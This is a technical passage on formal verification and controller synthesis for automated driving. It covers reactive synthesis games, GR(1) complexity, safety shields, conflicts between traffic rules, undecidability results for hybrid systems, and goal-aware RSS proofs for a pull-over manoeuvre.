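A rule can be grammatical, consistent and safe and still misstate the law. For example, the rule that omits the emergency vehicle is grammatical, uses familiar terms, and contradicts another rule only if the knowledge base contains one about stopping inside a junction. A solver such as Z3, which Rehan and colleagues suggest for the verification engine, compares formulas only with other formulas, so it cannot check a rule against what the legislators meant.

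People make the same kind of mistake. In words, Kuhlmann's rule for dense traffic lets the car reduce its safety gap only if its speed matches and it has indicated for two seconds. The formula includes the matching speed but omits the indicator and the dense traffic. Another formula is meant to stop the car from crossing solid lines in either direction, but as printed it restricts lane changes to the left twice and doesn't restrict those to the right, probably because of a typing error.

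Kuhlmann had planned to compute a controller from the formulas, but incompatible software versions made this impossible. The only automatic check showed that a basic set of formulas was satisfiable, meaning that at least one possible drive obeys them all. This rules out a contradiction among them but is little evidence that the rules are right.

Another way to test formal rules is to compare them with recorded traffic, as a study described by Mehdipour and colleagues did using a public dataset of drives. If a formula implies that nearly all drivers break the law, it is probably too strict. But this test does not catch formulas that are too weak, and a missing condition can make a rule either too weak or too strict. Someone who knows the law therefore has to compare each formula with the legal text, as Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues did for their 708 rules.

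### Synthesis as a game

Once the formulas are correct, an algorithm can search for a controller that satisfies them. Reactive synthesis treats this as an endless game in which the environment and the vehicle take turns, with the environment moving first. The vehicle wins if the whole drive satisfies the formulas. The controller is a strategy that wins whatever the environment may do.

In a small example junction, the ego vehicle is at the line, in the first half of the junction, in the second half, or past it. It may wait at the line, but once it has entered, it moves forward one position each turn. The main road has no car, a car near the junction, or a car in it. If there is no car, the road may stay empty or a car may come near. A car that is near enters the junction on the next turn and is gone the turn after that, when another car may already be near. The main-road car moves first in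 each turn, and a collision occurs if both vehicles are in the junction at the end of a turn.

| Main-road car | Ego at the line | Ego in first half | Ego in second half | Ego past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Near | Safe | Lost | Safe | Safe |
| In the junction | Safe | Collision | Collision | Safe |

The algorithm solves the game by working backwards from the two collisions. If the main-road car is near and the ego vehicle is in the first half, the main-road car will enter the junction while the ego vehicle moves into the second half. No choice can prevent the collision, so this state is lost. The ego vehicle can reach it only by leaving the line when a car is near, and it can always wait instead. The algorithm therefore stops with nine safe states, which form the controllable invariant.

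The resulting rule is to enter only when the main-road car is absent. This is the give-way rule, with p meaning "near or in the junction". The algorithm derived it solely from the requirement to avoid collisions. The result depends on how the main-road car may move. If that car had to give way, it could stop when near the junction, and the ego vehicle could safely enter in front of it.

A car that waits forever also obeys this rule, so the specification needs a second requirement, F past. The requirements are satisfiable, since the main road might be empty, but they are unrealisable, meaning no controller can guarantee them, because cars may keep coming along the main road without a gap. Kuhlmann's check could not have revealed this kind of problem.

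The usual remedy is an assumption. If the main road is clear again and again, or GF absent, the ego vehicle can wait for a gap and then cross. The specification becomes

GF absent → (G ¬collision ∧ F past)

This formula places no restrictions on the controller if the environment violates the assumptions, as noted in *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013). If the main road never clears, the formula is true even if the ego vehicle drives into the traffic. *Cautious Planning with Incremental Symbolic Perception* (Kamale, Haesaert and Vasile, 2022) uses a stricter version, in which the controller may not violate its guarantees before the environment violates its assumptions. At the junction, the ego vehicle then has to avoid collisions until another road user makes a move that the model excludes, such as a speeding car going from absent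 to in the junction in one turn. After such a move, collision avoidance is no longer guaranteed.

### The cost of solving the game

For LTL in general, the time needed is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, according to *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016). If a formula of length n took 2^(2^n) steps, a length of 4 would take 65,536 steps, 5 would take 4.3 billion, and 6 would take 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The algorithm first turns the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the drive and tracks which requirements are still open. It then converts this into a second automaton that can serve as the board for the game. Each of these two phases can increase the size exponentially. The problem is complete for doubly exponential time, so no algorithm can avoid such growth in the worst case. Krook adds that recent algorithms can still be used in practice for some general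 formulas.

Most applications avoid the problem by using a restricted form of LTL called GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1. A GR(1) specification may state only how the environment and the vehicle start, which moves they may make, and what they must do again and again. *Spectra* (2019) reports that this covers most of the well-known patterns in LTL specifications. But Kamale and colleagues note, for example, that GR(1) cannot directly express that something will eventually become true and stay true, such as a car being parked for good.

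They write a rule for roadworks in this form:

- **Start:** there are no roadworks, and the car is not driving slowly.
- **Moves:** if there are roadworks at the next moment, the car drives slowly at that moment.
- **Again and again:** there are moments without roadworks, and there are moments when the car is not driving slowly.

The verbal version of their rule also requires the car to drive at the maximum allowed speed when there are no roadworks. The formulas are weaker because they let the car drive slowly on an open road for hours, as long as it eventually speeds up.

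Kamale and colleagues use such rules for a car that recognises signs in stages. From a distance, it may detect only a yellow board, then identify it as a warning sign, and finally identify the specific warning. Each level of detail is a separate variable in the game, so the synthesised controller can respond to partial information, for instance by slowing down before it has identified the warning.

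*Vulnerabilities Analysis and Secure Controlling for Unmanned Aerial System* (2024) gives the time for GR(1) synthesis as O(n³), so it grows at most with the cube of the number of states n. But n grows exponentially with the number of true-or-false variables. Each added variable doubles n, which can make the computation eight times as long. The table assumes a computer that performs a billion steps per second and needs exactly n³ steps.

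| True-or-false variables | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 20 | About 1 million | 37 years |
| 30 | About 1 billion | 39 billion years |

A road model can easily need more than 20 variables. Kuhlmann's model divides a two-lane motorway into cells and gives each cell a variable that is true if the cell contains an obstacle. A stretch ten cells long already needs 20 variables before the model includes the ego vehicle. Deadlines add more states. With two turns per second, a ten-second limit needs a counter with 20 values, which multiplies the number of states by 20 and the computation time by up to 8,000.

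Real programs often take much less time than these upper limits because they don't handle states one at a time. Krook describes binary decision diagrams, which store a huge set of states as a compact logical function. The running time then depends on the size of the diagram. A very large set of states may have a small diagram or a large one, so the number of states alone isn't enough to predict the time.

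### Shields

An engineer who already has driving software may need only a shield rather than a complete controller. A shield passes on the software's chosen action if it is safe and otherwise replaces it with a safe one. For models with discrete moves, shields are the counterpart of filters that use control barrier functions.

The shield for the junction follows directly from the table of safe states. If the ego vehicle is at the line and the driving software commands it to enter while a car is near or in the junction, the shield changes the command to "wait". It leaves all other commands unchanged. The synthesis needs only the collision requirement, not F past or the assumption about gaps in the traffic.

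This makes shields faster to compute. For a pure safety requirement, the time grows roughly in proportion to the number of possible moves in the game, instead of with the cube of the number of states. A game with a million states and ten moves in each would take about ten million steps, less than a second on the computer in the table. But the number of states still doubles with every added variable. The shield also relies entirely on the driving software to make progress, so if the software never commands the car to enter, the car stays at the line.

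The vehicle applications that Mehdipour and colleagues describe mostly achieve the same effect without a discrete game. They embed a replaceable controller in an emergency controller that takes over only if the first one would do something unsafe. Researchers developed this for following a car, where the worst case is easy to calculate, and extended it to convoys and to cars cutting in. Others used worst-case distances to protect software that had learned to change lanes by trial and error.

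Ramadge and Wonham's supervisory control also restricts an existing system. The algorithm removes states from which the system could break a requirement or could no longer reach a goal, and repeats this until no such states remain. The result forbids as few actions as possible. Krook and colleagues tested whether this method could correct faults that formal verification had found in a lane-change planner. They also used supervisory control and GR(1) synthesis to build planners that bring an automated vehicle to a safe stop. Krook concluded that both methods work for such planners, but that it is hard to foresee and inspect how several requirements interact.

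### When a vehicle cannot obey every rule

Traffic rules often conflict. Suppose somebody is unloading a parked van in a narrow street with a solid centre line. An automated car behind the van has three options, and each breaks one rule.

| | Keep clear of people | Reach the destination on time | Stay in the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past within the lane | Broken | Kept | Kept |
| Cross the line | Kept | Kept | Broken |
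| Wait | Kept | Broken | Kept |

If all three rules are compulsory, no controller can satisfy them all, but ranking them by priority can resolve the conflict. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a framework that ranks rules and uses the ranking to compare possible trajectories. In a test based on this framework, a trajectory fails if the car had an alternative that would have broken only lower-ranking rules.

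Squeezing past fails whenever keeping clear of people ranks highest. The choice between the other two options depends on how punctuality and lane-keeping rank. If punctuality ranks higher, the car has to cross the line. If lane-keeping ranks higher, the car has to wait, perhaps until the van leaves. The framework also allows the two rules to be left unranked, in which case both options are acceptable. Without a rule about progress, waiting would break no rule and would always be the best choice.

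Under a strict order, the slightest breach of a higher rule outweighs any breach of a lower one, so a car might wait for an hour to avoid putting one wheel over a line. Numerical weights can allow a small breach to avoid a long delay, but if the delay is long enough, they could also allow the car to pass too close to a person. It seems sensible to use a strict order for rules that protect people and weights for the rest.

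Someone also has to choose the order or weights of the rules. Mehdipour and colleagues mention one study that learned weights from people's preferences between pairs of trajectories. Another collected judgements from the public on 92 traffic scenarios and used them to compare a ranked set of rules with several machine-learning models. Such surveys show what people find acceptable, which may differ from what a court would decide.

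Planners can also use priorities. In one approach, breaking a rule adds a penalty that depends on the rule's rank, and the planner looks for the route with the lowest total penalty. The two examples of this approach in the survey by Mehdipour and colleagues assume static surroundings, and one explicitly excludes other road users. With moving traffic, an engineer could go through the rules from the highest rank down and keep each one only if a controller can satisfy it together with the rules already kept. Ten rules would take ten runs of the synthesis program. But this method would remove a rule from the specification if it failed the test in even one rare situation, so the car might also ignore that rule on an empty road.

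## Why synthesis becomes infeasible as scenarios grow

SMOF's search failed on a model with 94 warning states, grid solvers can handle about six variables, and synthesis from temporal logic can take doubly exponential time. Traffic scenarios soon exceed these limits because each additional road user multiplies the number of possible situations. Some of this growth is avoidable, as a count for one scenario shows.

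### From a lorry to a junction

Suppose a model divides 100 metres of road into twenty 5-metre positions and speed into five classes. A vehicle then has 20 × 5 = 100 possible states. With only the ego vehicle and the stationary lorry, the model has just these 100 states, and a program can check them almost instantly.

If the ego vehicle follows a moving car, the two vehicles have 100 × 100 = 10,000 joint states. Most of these are redundant because the rule depends only on the gap and the two speeds. If the gap is divided into 20 classes, 500 combinations of gap and speeds are enough.

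At a junction, n other road users have 100ⁿ joint states, or 100ⁿ⁺¹ including the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle can pass before or after each of them, which gives up to 2ⁿ combinations. The last column of the table shows the number of states when a program examines the ego vehicle with one other road user at a time.

| Other road users | Joint states | Before-or-after combinations, at most | States examined in pairs |
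|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 10⁸ | 8 | 30,000 |
| 5 | 10¹² | 32 | 50,000 |
| 10 | 10²² | 1,024 | 100,000 |
| 20 | 10⁴² | About 1 million | 200,000 |

A program that examines a billion joint states per second would need 17 minutes for five other road users and about 300,000 years for ten.

### Growth that an engineer can avoid

Considering the automated vehicle with one other road user at a time keeps the work proportional to the number of road users. RSS does this for cars on the same road. The approach works only if a single response, such as braking, is safe towards all of them, and if the worst movement of each road user does not depend on what the others do.

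Treating similar road users as interchangeable saves less. It makes no difference which of two identical cars is 20 metres away and which is 50, so the model only has to record how many cars are in each state. For ten cars, this cuts the program's running time from 300,000 years to 49 days. For 20 cars, the program would still need almost 80 million years.

The 2ⁿ combinations are an upper limit that real junctions rarely approach. Cars in a single lane cannot pass each other. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses this fact to split a proof about two cars into two independent cases, with the ego vehicle either behind or in front. If the ego vehicle crosses a lane of ten cars, it can go before the first, after the last or through one of the nine gaps, which makes 11 options instead of 1,024.

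Crossing several lanes is not necessarily much harder to plan than crossing one. Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting at the line and takes two seconds to cross the near lane and another two to cross the far lane. One car blocks the near lane for the next three seconds, and another blocks the far lane from second 5 to second 8. With only the near-lane car, the ego vehicle could start after three seconds, and with only the far-lane car, it could start at once. With both, it has to wait six seconds. Each car rules out one interval of starting times, so n cars leave at most n + 1 intervals to choose from, and a program can find these by sorting the excluded intervals.

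This shortcut assumes that the ego vehicle always crosses the same way and knows roughly when the other cars will arrive. If the ego vehicle may also wait between lanes, it can choose a gap in each lane separately, so four lanes with five cars each give 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations instead of 21.

Some of the growth remains even when the program examines road users in pairs. Suppose a cyclist is beside the ego vehicle, a car is close behind, and an oncoming car drifts over the centre line. Braking increases the danger from behind, and swerving endangers the cyclist. Examining pairs cannot show whether any response is safe towards all three, so the program needs a joint model with 10⁸ states. It also needs a joint model when road users react to each other, for example when one driver brakes for a pedestrian and the next one swerves.

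### Road users the ego vehicle cannot see

When road users are hidden, the ego vehicle cannot determine the exact state of the traffic around it. Suppose a parked van blocks the view of a side road. There may be no car behind it, or a car in any of 100 states, so 101 situations look the same. As time passes, the ego vehicle can exclude some of them, because a fast car close to the junction would already have appeared. A controller that uses this information has to respond to the set of situations that remain possible, and 101 situations form about 2.5 × 10³⁰ such sets. With two hidden cars, the number of sets has more than 3,000 digits.

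Engineers can usually avoid tracking these sets by assuming the worst. *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2024) defines a visibility zone for the ego vehicle, which ends where the vehicle can no longer see along its own route or, at a junction, along the other road. A cautious rule assumes that a car is always just outside this zone and approaching at the speed limit. If the limit is 50 km/h and the ego vehicle needs four seconds to cross, it must be able to see 56 metres along the other road. The rule only has to consider this one imaginary car because any real hidden car is either farther away or slower.

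Such rules can make the ego vehicle very slow. Suppose a child could step out from behind a van 10 metres ahead. With half a second to react and a braking rate of 6 m/s², the ego vehicle can stop in time only if it is driving at 30 km/h or less. In a street lined with parked cars, where a child could appear 3 metres ahead, the limit drops to 13 km/h.

### Why reachability is undecidable for hybrid systems

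A problem can have many states and still be easy to solve. If distance and speed are exact numbers, the lorry problem has infinitely many states, but one line of algebra solves it. Computer scientists have therefore also studied how hard such problems are for any possible algorithm.

The best-known result is about reachability, the question of whether a hybrid system can ever enter a given catastrophic state. Synthesis is at least as hard, because if a model gives the ego vehicle only one action, a safe rule exists exactly when the catastrophic state is unreachable.

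Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998), in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, located the boundary between decidable and undecidable cases. In their rectangular automata, each variable changes at a rate between fixed limits, which depend on the current mode. For example, the water in a tank may rise by 1 to 3 centimetres per second when a valve is in one position, and fall by 2 to 4 when it is in the other. An algorithm can always decide reachability if the model obeys two restrictions:

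- it never compares variables that have different limits on their rates;
- whenever these limits change for a variable, the variable starts again from a new value in a given interval.

If either restriction is dropped, the problem becomes undecidable. Adding a single stopwatch, which either runs or stands still, to a model that otherwise contains only ordinary clocks is enough to make it undecidable. A car that stops at a red light and then drives on breaks the second restriction in the same way, because its position stops changing and then continues from the same value.

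The proof uses machines with two counters, which can add one to a counter, subtract one, and test for zero. Such machines can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide in every case whether one of them will stop. A hybrid system can simulate such a machine by storing a counter's value n as a clock reading of 1/2ⁿ. Halving the reading adds one, and doubling it subtracts one. If the system reaches the catastrophic state exactly when the machine stops, an algorithm that decides reachability would also decide whether the machine stops, which is impossible.

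According to *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011), reachability remains undecidable even within a single unit of time if variables can both rise and fall. The models in the proof can fit an arbitrarily long computation into that unit because nothing limits how often they change mode. With a time limit, reachability becomes decidable for rectangular automata that have only positive rates and don't compare variables with each other.

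### Why planning among moving obstacles is hard

*Motion Planning in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, by Reif and Sharir, studies a problem without uncertainty, in which a body must reach a given place at a given time and knows in advance how every obstacle will move. The problem is PSPACE-hard for a speed-limited disc moving in three dimensions among rotating obstacles. This means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for a PSPACE-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

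In the proof, tubes, boxes and rotating half-discs simulate a computer. The time at which the disc returns to its starting point encodes the contents of the computer's memory. The half-discs turn at different speeds and open and close the exits of each box, so the binary digits of the time determine which way the disc must go. Other boxes then delay the disc so that the time of its next return encodes the next step of the computation. The disc returns to its starting point at the required time only if the computer accepts its input. Wang and Sutner (1998) credit an early paper by Sutner and Maass with the same hardness result and add that some special cases have efficient algorithms.

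The problem is harder still if an opponent chases the body. A pursuit game in three dimensions, with fixed obstacles and limits on both players' speeds, is EXPTIME-hard, so provably no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

Hidden information also makes games with finitely many states harder to solve. The collision games in the previous section are quick to solve because the controller observes the whole state. If it cannot distinguish some states, deciding whether it has a safe strategy is EXPTIME-complete. The standard algorithm works with sets of possible states, as in the example of the car behind the van.

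The proof that exponential time is unavoidable in the worst case uses a game in which the controller must write out a long computation while the opponent tracks one memory cell. The controller loses if it gets that cell wrong. Since it can't observe which cell the opponent is tracking, it has to get every cell right. An algorithm that decides who wins must therefore determine the outcome of the computation.

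### What the theorems mean for ordinary traffic

All of these results describe the worst case. They show that some models in a class are hard, and the proofs construct such models on purpose. If a car's position stored the number 30 as 1/2³⁰ of a metre, for example, the controller would have to measure it to about a billionth of a metre. Reif and Sharir name collision avoidance on highways as an application, but their proof needs rotating obstacles and a third dimension, so it does not show that planning on a flat road is hard. For the flat case, they give a polynomial-time algorithm that works if the number of obstacles is constant and nothing rotates.

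The table lists restrictions that make these problems easier, and what each one gives up.

| Restriction | Result | What the model gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Variables start again when their rate limits change, and the model compares none with different limits | Reachability is decidable with polynomial memory | The exact position of a car when it starts to brake |
| A time limit, positive rates and no comparisons between variables | Reachability is decidable | Falling speeds, shrinking gaps and everything after the time limit |
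| A fixed number of decisions, and motion described by polynomials | Quantifier elimination, a general procedure for real arithmetic, decides reachability, though the cost can be doubly exponential | Everything after the last decision |
| A constant number of convex obstacles in a plane, moving at fixed velocities without rotating | Planning takes polynomial time | Turning vehicles, and drivers who react |
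| One imaginary car at the edge of the view instead of all hidden cars | The controller need not track sets of states | Speed at blind junctions and beside parked cars |

Under the first restriction, for example, the model replaces the car's position with an interval each time the car starts to brake. If the interval is 10 metres long, the rule must be safe even if the car is at the end nearer to the obstacle, so the car may have to brake up to 10 metres too early.

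The theorems therefore leave open how hard it is to generate rules for ordinary traffic, and practical attempts are better evidence. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) presents an algorithm that computes the assumptions needed to prove a control strategy safe at an intersection. Such a proof is therefore feasible when the strategy is supplied. Finding the strategy as well is harder, and Bozga and Sifakis judge that synthesis from formal requirements has limited practical value because it takes so much computation.

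### When the computation does not finish

When synthesis yields no usable rule, people tend to blame the size of the problem, and at a junction with ten other road users they are probably right. The program runs out of time or memory before it finds a rule, but one may still exist, as it did for the runway robot.

An engineer can test whether the size of the scenario is making synthesis slow by removing road users and measuring the running time. Suppose the program takes one second with two other road users, 100 seconds with three and nearly three hours with four. At that rate of growth, it would need about 12 days for five, so the engineer should simplify the model or divide it into parts.

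### When no safe and useful rule exists

Synthesis can fail because no controller meets the requirements, and a faster computer does not help in that case. For example, a wall at a junction may limit the ego vehicle's view to 40 metres. If cars on the main road may drive at 50 km/h and need not brake, the ego vehicle has to see 56 metres before it can enter safely. If it waits, it stays safe but never gets across. An exhaustive program therefore finishes and reports that the requirements cannot be met.

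The engineer can then drop the requirement to make progress and run the program again. At this junction, it returns the rule "wait", which shows that safety and progress conflict. If the program still finds no rule in another scenario, no controller can guarantee safety from the starting state, for example because a child is 5 metres in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* excludes such starting states from its theorem for this reason.

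A proof can also show that no better rule is possible. *Slow Down, Move Over* shows that if two cars start even slightly closer together than the RSS distance, some behaviour that the rules allow leads to a collision. An engineer who wants a shorter gap therefore has to change the assumptions, such as how hard the car ahead can brake. At the blind junction, the ego vehicle could creep forward until it can see 56 metres, or the engineer could assume that other drivers slow down for a car they can see.

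A coarse model can also lead synthesis to find no rule when one exists. If the model divides the road into 5-metre segments, a car 58 metres away is treated as 55 metres away, so the program forbids a crossing that needs 56 metres. If a finer model yields a rule, the coarse division of the road caused the earlier failure.

### When nobody can write the model or the requirement

Sometimes the difficulty arises before the computation starts, because nobody knows everything a pedestrian might do after stopping halfway across the road. *Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia, 2021) describes such a pedestrian with a short program in which she walks 4 to 7 metres and hesitates for 1 to 3 seconds. This is enough for many useful tests, but it does not cover a pedestrian who turns back or waves the car on. When the researchers repeated some of the simulated tests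 on a track with a real car, the car's path differed significantly from the simulated one, although its behaviour was broadly similar.

The surroundings are also hard to model because cars placed at random on a road produce unrealistic or even physically impossible traffic, and because the images from a single camera have millions of dimensions.

There may also be no agreed requirement to express as a formula. Mehdipour and colleagues report no consensus on how, and to what extent, automated vehicles should follow complex driving rules that may have different priorities. An engineer can still choose a formula, but other people may reject the resulting behaviour.

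This failure is easy to miss because synthesis may finish quickly and return a rule that is correct for the model. To detect it, an engineer has to compare the model with recorded traffic. If real road users do things the model excludes, the model is wrong. If experienced drivers and lawyers disagree about whether the vehicle behaved properly in a recorded situation, the requirement is still unsettled.

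Synthesis can also fail to find a safe rule because the model of other traffic is incomplete. Suppose nobody knows how fast hidden cars may approach, so the engineer allows any speed. The program then finds that the ego vehicle can never safely enter, even if a realistic speed limit would leave plenty of safe gaps.

### The 2018 challenge to automatic tools

Even a complete model can be unusable if no tool accepts it. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, wrote a precise version of RSS for cars on a straight road. They challenged the developers of automatic verification tools to answer five questions about it:

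- Does the policy prevent collisions if every car follows it?
- Does it still do so if the cars' positions deviate slightly?
- Can cars follow the policy at all?
- Can they still follow it if their positions deviate slightly?
- Does every accident have at least one responsible party?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already proved a simpler version safe by hand. But none of the nine automatic tools that Roohi and colleagues considered could express the problems, so the challenge gives no running times. None of the tools supported delays or the required tolerance of small deviations. Some could not handle nonlinear formulas or an acceleration known only to lie within limits. Most of the tools that could handle nonlinear motion needed limits on the variables and the length of the drive.

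Delays also affect whether a collision can occur. In the earlier table of RSS distances, two cars at 20 m/s need a gap of 40.4 metres if the response time is 0.5 seconds and they brake at 4 and 8 m/s². If the rear car sees the front car's position and speed half a second late, it may keep accelerating for a full second before it brakes. It then needs a gap of 56.5 metres, so the original gap is 16.1 metres too short.

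Roohi and colleagues argue informally that cars will crash if they use the original distances but their observations are delayed, and they do not know how to repair the policy. A longer response time would solve the problem in the example, but only because the rear car never accelerates at more than 2 m/s². The challenge version of the policy limits acceleration only in dangerous situations, so there may be no distance that is always enough.

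Researchers have since proved part of RSS with a computer's help. Hasuo recommended proof programs that accept human guidance, such as KeYmaera X. *Slow Down, Move Over* used KeYmaera X for two cars travelling in the same direction or towards each other. The researchers supplied the central condition. For cars travelling in the same direction, the condition is that the rear car can always stop before the point where the front car would stop. They also had to add intermediate steps to make the arithmetic manageable. The proof assumes observations without delay and does not cover sideways movement. The argument does not carry over directly to sideways movement because cars can change their sideways direction without stopping in between.

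*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) still cites the challenge as evidence that "one button" tools have difficulty with RSS and mentions no automatic solution.

Proofs about other driving software also need human help. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) describes a KeYmaera X proof for a controller from Autoware, an open-source driving system. An automatic procedure proved most parts of the central condition, but only after the researchers divided the problem into enough cases. Two parts needed further cases and algebra. The researchers also had to redo earlier proofs from scratch because recent versions of KeYmaera X no longer offered some of the procedures those proofs used.

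## Splitting a complex scenario into simpler ones

When a traffic scenario is too large to solve as a whole, researchers divide it into parts and derive a rule for each. RSS already has separate rules for separate scenarios, and using a rule outside its scenario can be dangerous. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* mentions a report that the autopilot in CARLA, a driving simulator, behaved dangerously at an intersection even with a library of RSS rules as a safeguard. The library essentially applied the rule for following a car.

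A manoeuvre with several stages needs more than one such rule. *Proving Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles* (Hasuo, 2023) presents goal-aware RSS, an extension of RSS that Hasuo developed with colleagues. A goal-aware rule guarantees that the vehicle avoids collisions and also completes the manoeuvre.

### Pulling over among three cars

In Hasuo's main example, an automated car, called the ego vehicle, has to stop at a given place on the hard shoulder. It is in the lane farther from the shoulder. Cars 1 and 2 are in the lane between, with car 2 in front, and car 3 is ahead of the ego vehicle in the same lane.

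The original RSS rules prevent collisions with all three cars but do not help the ego vehicle reach the shoulder. It could stay safely in its lane and drive past the stopping place. To change lanes, it can either merge between cars 1 and 2 or let car 1 pass and merge behind it. For the first option, the ego vehicle may have to accelerate, and it may then be going too fast to stop in time.

Hasuo and his colleagues reason about such manoeuvres in a logic that extends Tony Hoare's method for proving computer programs correct. Its statements have the form

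{P} α {Q} : S

The four parts are:

- P, the precondition, which holds at the start;
- α, the sequence of control actions;
- Q, the goal, which holds at the end;
- S, the safety condition, which holds throughout.

The statement is true if, from every state that satisfies P, the actions α end with Q true and never violate S. For the stationary lorry, P is a gap longer than the stopping distance, α is full braking, Q is a speed of zero and S is a gap above zero. Because α has to end, a car that waits in its lane forever does not satisfy the statement.

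Two statements can be joined if the goal of the first is the precondition of the second. If {P} α {Q} : S and {Q} β {R} : S hold, then {P} α; β {R} : S also holds, where α; β means α followed by β. An engineer can therefore prove each stage of a manoeuvre separately.

### Working backwards from the shoulder

Hasuo's procedure has four steps:

1. Split the manoeuvre into parts, each with its own goal.
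2. Choose a response for each part.
3. Compute the precondition of the last part, add it to the goal of the part before, and continue backwards to the start.
4. Combine the results into one rule.

The pull-over manoeuvre has seven parts in all, because the two ways of merging share only the final stop. The table shows the four parts for merging between cars 1 and 2, from *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*. The ego vehicle must also stay within the speed limit and its own acceleration and braking limits.

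| Part | Goal | Safety condition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare to merge | Safe gaps to cars 1 and 2, same speed as car 2 | Safe gap to car 3 | Accelerate, cruise and brake as needed |
| Change to the middle lane | In the middle lane | Safe gaps to cars 2 and 3, no faster than car 2 | Cruise, then brake |
| Change to the shoulder | On the shoulder | Safe gap to car 2, no faster than car 2 | Cruise, then brake |
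| Stop | Stationary at the stopping place | On the shoulder | Cruise, then brake |

The calculation starts with the last part. On the shoulder, the ego vehicle can stop at the right place if

distance to the stopping place ≥ v²/2B

where v is its speed and B its comfortable braking rate. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and 4 m/s², this distance is 50 metres. If the stopping place is 200 metres away, the ego vehicle cruises for 7.5 seconds and then brakes for 5.

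This condition now becomes part of the goal for changing to the shoulder. The precondition of that part is therefore that the ego vehicle:

- is in the middle lane and moving, but no faster than car 2;
- has a safe gap to car 2;
- is still at least v²/2B from the stopping place.

The required distance to the stopping place has not grown, because the ego vehicle can brake while changing lanes and, as with the lorry, braking keeps the condition true.

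The first part is where the requirements compete. Suppose all four cars are driving at 20 m/s and the ego vehicle is level with car 1. It can accelerate at 2 m/s², and any car in front may brake at up to 8 m/s². The formula in this example has no response time, so the safe gap between two cars at 20 m/s is 25 metres. To merge in front of car 1, the ego vehicle has to pull 25 metres ahead of it and slow down to 20 m/s again, which takes 6.1 seconds and 147 metres of road. If the lengths of the cars are ignored, this is possible only if:

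- car 2 is at least 50 metres ahead of car 1, which leaves 25 metres on each side of the ego vehicle;
- car 3 is at least 91 metres ahead at the start, because the ego vehicle reaches 28.2 m/s (101 km/h) while still behind it;
- the stopping place is at least 197 metres ahead, which is 147 metres for the acceleration and 50 for the stop.

Gentler acceleration would need less room behind car 3 but more road before the stopping place.

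If the stopping place is only 150 metres ahead, the ego vehicle can still merge behind car 1. After braking for two seconds, it is 8 metres behind car 1 and has slowed to 12 m/s. It then needs 18 metres to stop, while car 1 needs at least 25, so the required gap is zero.

The finished rule covers both options. Its condition is that at least one precondition holds, and its response is the sequence of actions for that precondition. A monitor can let the driving software continue until the last remaining precondition is about to fail.

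Hasuo describes two tests of this rule. In the first, the driving software without a monitor cut in dangerously. A monitor with the original RSS rule prevented this, but the car never reached the shoulder. With the goal-aware rule, the car braked, merged behind the other vehicle and reached the shoulder. In the second test, all three versions reached the shoulder safely, but the car with the goal-aware rule got there fastest because it accelerated and merged in front. The tests show that planning further ahead can make a car safer and less hesitant, but two scenarios are too few to show how often this happens.

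### What people do and what the tools do

The procedure is only partly automatic. A person, whom Hasuo calls a proof engineer, decides how to split each scenario and chooses the responses. For the pull-over rule, the researchers also applied the rules of the logic by hand and used Mathematica, an algebra program, for steps such as solving quadratic equations. Hasuo points out that finding a proof is hard but checking one is easy, so regulators or the public could check the result.

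Junctions need more automation because the vehicles interact in more ways. Each vehicle has several modes, such as approaching, waiting or turning, and listing all the combinations by hand easily leads to mistakes. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* therefore describes each vehicle separately as a graph. Each node is a mode with its own equations of motion, and the vehicle switches to another mode as soon as a stated condition becomes true. A program combines the graphs and computes the precondition for a response that a person has specified.

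They tried this on a car turning right across the path of an oncoming car, in a country where traffic drives on the left. In their experiments, the computed condition was safe and not overly cautious.

### When another car changes speed

The proof for the pull-over rule assumes that the other three cars keep a constant speed. The original RSS rule assumes much less, since it allows for the car ahead braking at any moment. Drivers often change speed when someone merges in front of them, so the constant-speed assumption will sometimes fail.

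*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) adds a second layer of rules. As long as the other cars keep their speed, the ego vehicle follows the goal-aware rule. If one of them speeds up or slows down, the ego vehicle falls back on the original RSS rule and gives up the guarantee that it will reach the shoulder.

To prove that this works, they extend the logic to statements of the form

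A : [P] α [Q] : G

Here A is an assumption about the surroundings that must hold throughout, and G is what the vehicle guarantees throughout in return. The other letters mean the same as before. The layered controller's strong guarantee is that the vehicle stays safe and reaches its goal if the other cars keep their speed. Its weak guarantee is safety alone, which requires only the weaker assumptions of the original rule. Eberhart and colleagues also built the controller and report that it stayed safe and reached the goal when possible.

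The switch from the driving software to the safe response can come too late. The original method for goal-aware RSS did not prove that the switching component was correct. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* adds this component for parts of the pull-over manoeuvre. In Event-B, an engineer starts with a coarse model and adds detail step by step, proving each time that the new model agrees with the previous one. The researchers first modelled only the vehicle's position and speed, then the switching, and finally the individual manoeuvres.

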